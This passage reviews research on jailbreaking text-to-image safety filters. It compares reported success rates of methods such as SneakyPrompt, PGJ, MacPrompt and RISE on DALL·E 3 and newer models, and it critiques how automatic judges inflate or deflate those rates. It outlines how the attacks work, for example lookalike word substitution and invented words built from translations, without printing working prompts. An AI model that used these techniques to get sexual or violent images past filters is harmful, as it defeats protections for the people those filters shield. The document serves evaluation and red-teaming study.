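The methods Kharlapenko and colleagues retested included SneakyPrompt, which had got past DALL·E 2's filter 57% of the time in 2023. Its developers did not test DALL·E 3, which came out later.

The second was Perception-Guided Jailbreak (PGJ), from Huang, Liang and colleagues (not the team behind *AEGIS*), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* (2024). This is the lookalike method that Li and colleagues also tested, and it uses a language model to choose the substitutes. Its 72% success rate on DALL·E 3, with 100 prompts from five categories, is the rate at which prompts got past the filter. The researchers checked how well the pictures matched the original requests, but not whether each one broke a rule. In a larger test on DALL·E 3, 98% of the prompts about illegal acts got through, compared with 60.5% of the pornographic ones.

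The third method, *MacPrompt* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), joins pieces of a word's translations into an invented word, as Millière did in 2022, and adjusts the pieces automatically. In a harmless test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the invented words produced a cat on the first try 86% of the time and within five tries 98% of the time. For forbidden content, Ye and colleagues reported success rates of 65% on DALL·E 3 and 96% on Doubao, a Chinese service. They used automatic detectors to judge the pictures.

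Kharlapenko and colleagues first repeated each method on an easier, downloadable generator, to check that their copy worked, and then moved to DALL·E 3.

| Method | Easier generator, original result | Easier generator, repeat | DALL·E 3, method's own judge | DALL·E 3, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| PGJ | 100% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| MacPrompt | 96% | 92% | 0% | 0% |

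The fourth column rules out the explanation that these methods seemed to work only because their judges were too generous. If that were so, the same judges should still have reported successes, but they reported none. PGJ is a partial exception, because its original test had no judge of individual pictures, and *RISE* doesn't specify what it used instead.

The zeros are uncertain because Kharlapenko and colleagues may not have reproduced the attacks faithfully. PGJ's original prompts aren't public, and GPT-4 now refuses to do the rewriting, so they used an uncensored language model of their own. They rebuilt MacPrompt from its published description. Their good results on easier generators don't prove that the copies were faithful, because almost any attack works on those generators. When Huang, Liang and colleagues compared five attacks on SDXL, one of the generators used for these checks,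 all five scored 100%, including one that scored only 14% on DALL·E 3. A poor copy of PGJ could likewise succeed on SDXL but fail on a harder generator.

SneakyPrompt doesn't have this problem, since Kharlapenko and colleagues ran its developers' code on about 200 prompts. Even so, a method that succeeds 1.5% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing on all 200.

### How judges can disagree about the same pictures

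To find out which automatic judges to trust, Kharlapenko and colleagues had people label about 1,300 generated pictures as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation. Only the explicit ones counted as violations. They then compared each judge with the human labels on two measures:

Precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

Recall = correct flags ÷ all violating pictures

One set held 189 pictures from DALL·E 3, and people had labelled 53 of them explicit. NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, flagged six pictures, four of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 67%, but its recall, the share of explicit pictures it caught, was only 8%. InternVL2, a general-purpose model that interprets pictures, flagged about 120, 42 of them correctly. Its recall was much higher, at 79%, but its precision was 35% because it also flagged about 78 acceptable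 pictures.

The next table gives approximate counts for five judges, calculated from the published percentages. CLIP-NSFW is another detector of sexual content. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a Google model that Kharlapenko and colleagues gave detailed written criteria.

| Judge | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Violations missed | Share of pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 4 | 2 | 49 | 3% |
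| CLIP-NSFW | 6 | 18 | 47 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37 | 18 | 16 | 29% |
| Q16 | 30 | 81 | 23 | 59% |
| InternVL2 | 42 | 78 | 11 | 63% |

People put the true share at 28%. For the same images, the reported rate could range from 3% to 63% depending only on the judge. Gemini's total is almost exactly right, but only because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out.

The 28% is not DALL·E 3's failure rate, because Kharlapenko and colleagues deliberately chose many pictures that Gemini had scored highly. Violations are much rarer in ordinary output, so false alarms would make up a larger share of every judge's flags there. The strict labelling also makes some judges look worse, because flagging a borderline picture always counted as an error. Another team might reasonably have counted some of those pictures as violations.

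People didn't agree closely with each other either. Fleiss' kappa measures their agreement, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity, depending on the generator. For the other categories on DALL·E 3, it ranged from 0.24 for hate to 0.38 for self-injury. The annotators had no detailed rubric or examples, which probably lowered agreement.

Automatic judges seem to do much better when violations are blatant. On Leonardo.ai, a more permissive service, CLIP-NSFW had a precision of 70% and a recall of 95%, compared with 25% and 11% on DALL·E 3. A strict service blocks the obvious pictures, so those that remain are harder to classify. This may explain why *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports high agreement between people and its automatic scoring on 100 pictures. Its attack succeeded more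 than 80% of the time against several of the defences in the paper, but scoring with a second detector lowered one result from 100% to 84% and raised another from 80% to 86%. In *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), the choice of judge also changed which set of attack prompts looked strongest.

### Attacks that learn to fool the judge

A judge's errors distort the reported success rate more when an attack uses the judge's scores to improve its prompts. Suppose a judge mistakes foxes for cats, and a program keeps the prompts that score highest. The program may end up with prompts that produce foxes, which are then counted as getting past the cat filter nearly every time.

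Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the success rates of two recent methods, which train a language model to write attack prompts, depended on the judge. They ran each method with its usual kind of judge, then had Gemini rescore the same pictures. For their version of FGPI, tested on a local generator, successes fell from 55 of 75 prompts to 5.

The success rate of the other method, RPG-RT, fell from 52% to 0.3% on DALL·E 3, but that comparison exaggerates the fall because the first figure is a share of prompts (17 of 33) and the second is a share of pictures (3 of 990). The three pictures may have come from three different prompts, so the second rate could be as high as 9% if measured by prompt.

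### What happened when moderation was stricter

The clearest experiment on the effect of a stricter filter used FLUX.2, a downloadable image generator, with OpenAI's moderation service. The service scores how likely a picture is to be sexual, and the provider sets the score at which pictures are blocked. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained attacks with the limit at 0.85, which blocks only the most obvious cases, and then lowered it to 0.05. They used Gemini to judge the pictures both times.

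| Attack | Limit of 0.85 | Limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| FGPI, trained with its usual judge | 2.9% | 0% |
| FGPI, trained with Gemini | 8.3% | 0% |
| Curiosity, trained with Gemini | 13.0% | 0% |

Training under the strict limit from the start didn't help, because there were almost no successes to learn from. While collecting training examples for FGPI, the team got 51 violating pictures from 1,444 tries under the loose limit and 3 from 1,550 under the strict one.

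The experiment included no harmless prompts, so it did not measure how many harmless images the stricter limit blocks. A limit of 0.05 probably blocks many pictures of beaches and swimming pools. A filter that refused everything would also have reduced the success rate to zero.

### RISE's own success rate

RISE is also the name of the company's own attack. The attack has a language model repeatedly revise general guidance for writing prompts and keeps the versions that score best. It made three pictures per prompt, and the table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one sexual violation in the final stage.

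| Generator | According to Gemini | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.06% | 3.27% |

DALL·E 3 was therefore not immune, even though the three older methods failed on it. The attack had already made up to 2,500 tries on each system to learn what worked, so these odds don't apply to a casual user.

The 13% is also the highest figure for nudity alone, and the estimated rates on Nano Banana 2 were higher for self-injury (47.0%) and graphic violence (20.9%). Checking every picture would have taken too long, so Kharlapenko and colleagues multiplied the success rate based on Gemini's judgments by Gemini's precision on a labelled sample. For graphic violence, that was 54.9% × 0.38. The method is rough because it ignores violations that Gemini missed and applies a precision measured on single pictures to prompts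 with three pictures each.

White Circle, the company behind the study, has a commercial interest in the results. Its product page, *Control AI Safety*, advertises automated red teaming and guardrails. The company gains if customers believe that AI companies' own filters fail and that its testing method finds failures others miss. Nolan (2026), in *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue*, reported that its investors include OpenAI's head of developer experience, which could create an opposing interest.

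The company's own researchers also labelled the pictures, and the paper doesn't say whether they knew which method had made each one. Generous labelling could have inflated the 13%. The labelling is less of a concern for the three zeros, because the older methods' own judges found no successes either.

### Testing the explanations

Weaker targets explain more of the range than any other factor. The same team ran the same three methods on several generators and got 92% to 100% on the easier ones and 0% on DALL·E 3. The FLUX.2 experiment, which changed only the moderation, supports this. High scores on old generators are still common. *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (September 2026) reports up to 99% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but that result is very weak evidence about current services.

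But Mustafa and colleagues also reported success rates of 69% to 74% on commercial services. The two studies' most comparable results are for Google's models, where the April paper reports 71.33% for Gemini and *RISE* reports 9.47% for nudity on Nano Banana 2, a Gemini image model. The April paper doesn't identify the version it tested, so the models may differ.

Generous judging probably explains part of that gap. To explain all of it, 91 of the 111 successes behind Sora's 74% (111 of 150 attempts) would have to be wrong, an error rate of 82%, to bring the result down to 13%. Q16 was wrong in 73% of its flags on the DALL·E 3 pictures, so an error rate that high is conceivable, especially if the April study counted artistic or educational pictures that the rules allow. On GPT-Image-2, *RISE* found a success rate of 3.27%, while Li and colleagues had earlier reported 22.2% using automatic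 judges and different prompts.

Reported rates also depend on the category of content tested. The estimates for Nano Banana 2 differ fivefold between nudity and self-injury, so a study that mixes categories can report a higher rate than one limited to nudity. Category can't explain PGJ's fall to zero, since 60.5% of its pornographic prompts got past DALL·E 3's filter in 2024. Part of that fall comes from counting violations instead of bypasses, and the rest could come from changes to DALL·E 3 or from an imperfect copy of the method.

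Providers may also have patched the prompts that once worked. Kharlapenko and colleagues say this often happens, and they found that RPG-RT's few successes depended on its human-written starting prompts. With simpler starting prompts, it had none. But they generated new prompts for PGJ, so to stop it OpenAI would have had to tighten its filters more generally, not just ban the old wordings. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same prompts on dated versions of DALL·E 3, and nobody has published such a test.

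### Company responses and later tests

In a separate case from June 2026, the security company Mindgard found that small changes to a widely known prompt template made ChatGPT produce sexualised and violent pictures. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) credits the BBC with the original report. OpenAI said it had investigated and added safeguards against that type of prompt. According to InternetUA, the researchers then found other ways around the new restrictions. Mindgard sells security testing, so it has an interest like White Circle's, but OpenAI's added safeguards suggest that the original problem was real.

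Kharlapenko and colleagues say they coordinate with affected companies before publication, and they are withholding their prompts and the guidance that produced them. More than 90% of the attack's prompts failed on the newest models from OpenAI and Google. Press coverage made the attack sound more dependable. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) said that it reportedly worked "with relative consistency".

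Filters don't necessarily improve with time. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reran the Brennan Center for Justice's spring tests of six image generators in October and found real safety improvements at only one company. The tests covered election disinformation, which providers handle under different rules from nudity, so the results don't contradict *RISE*. But they show why success rates should be reported with the date and model version as well as the category.
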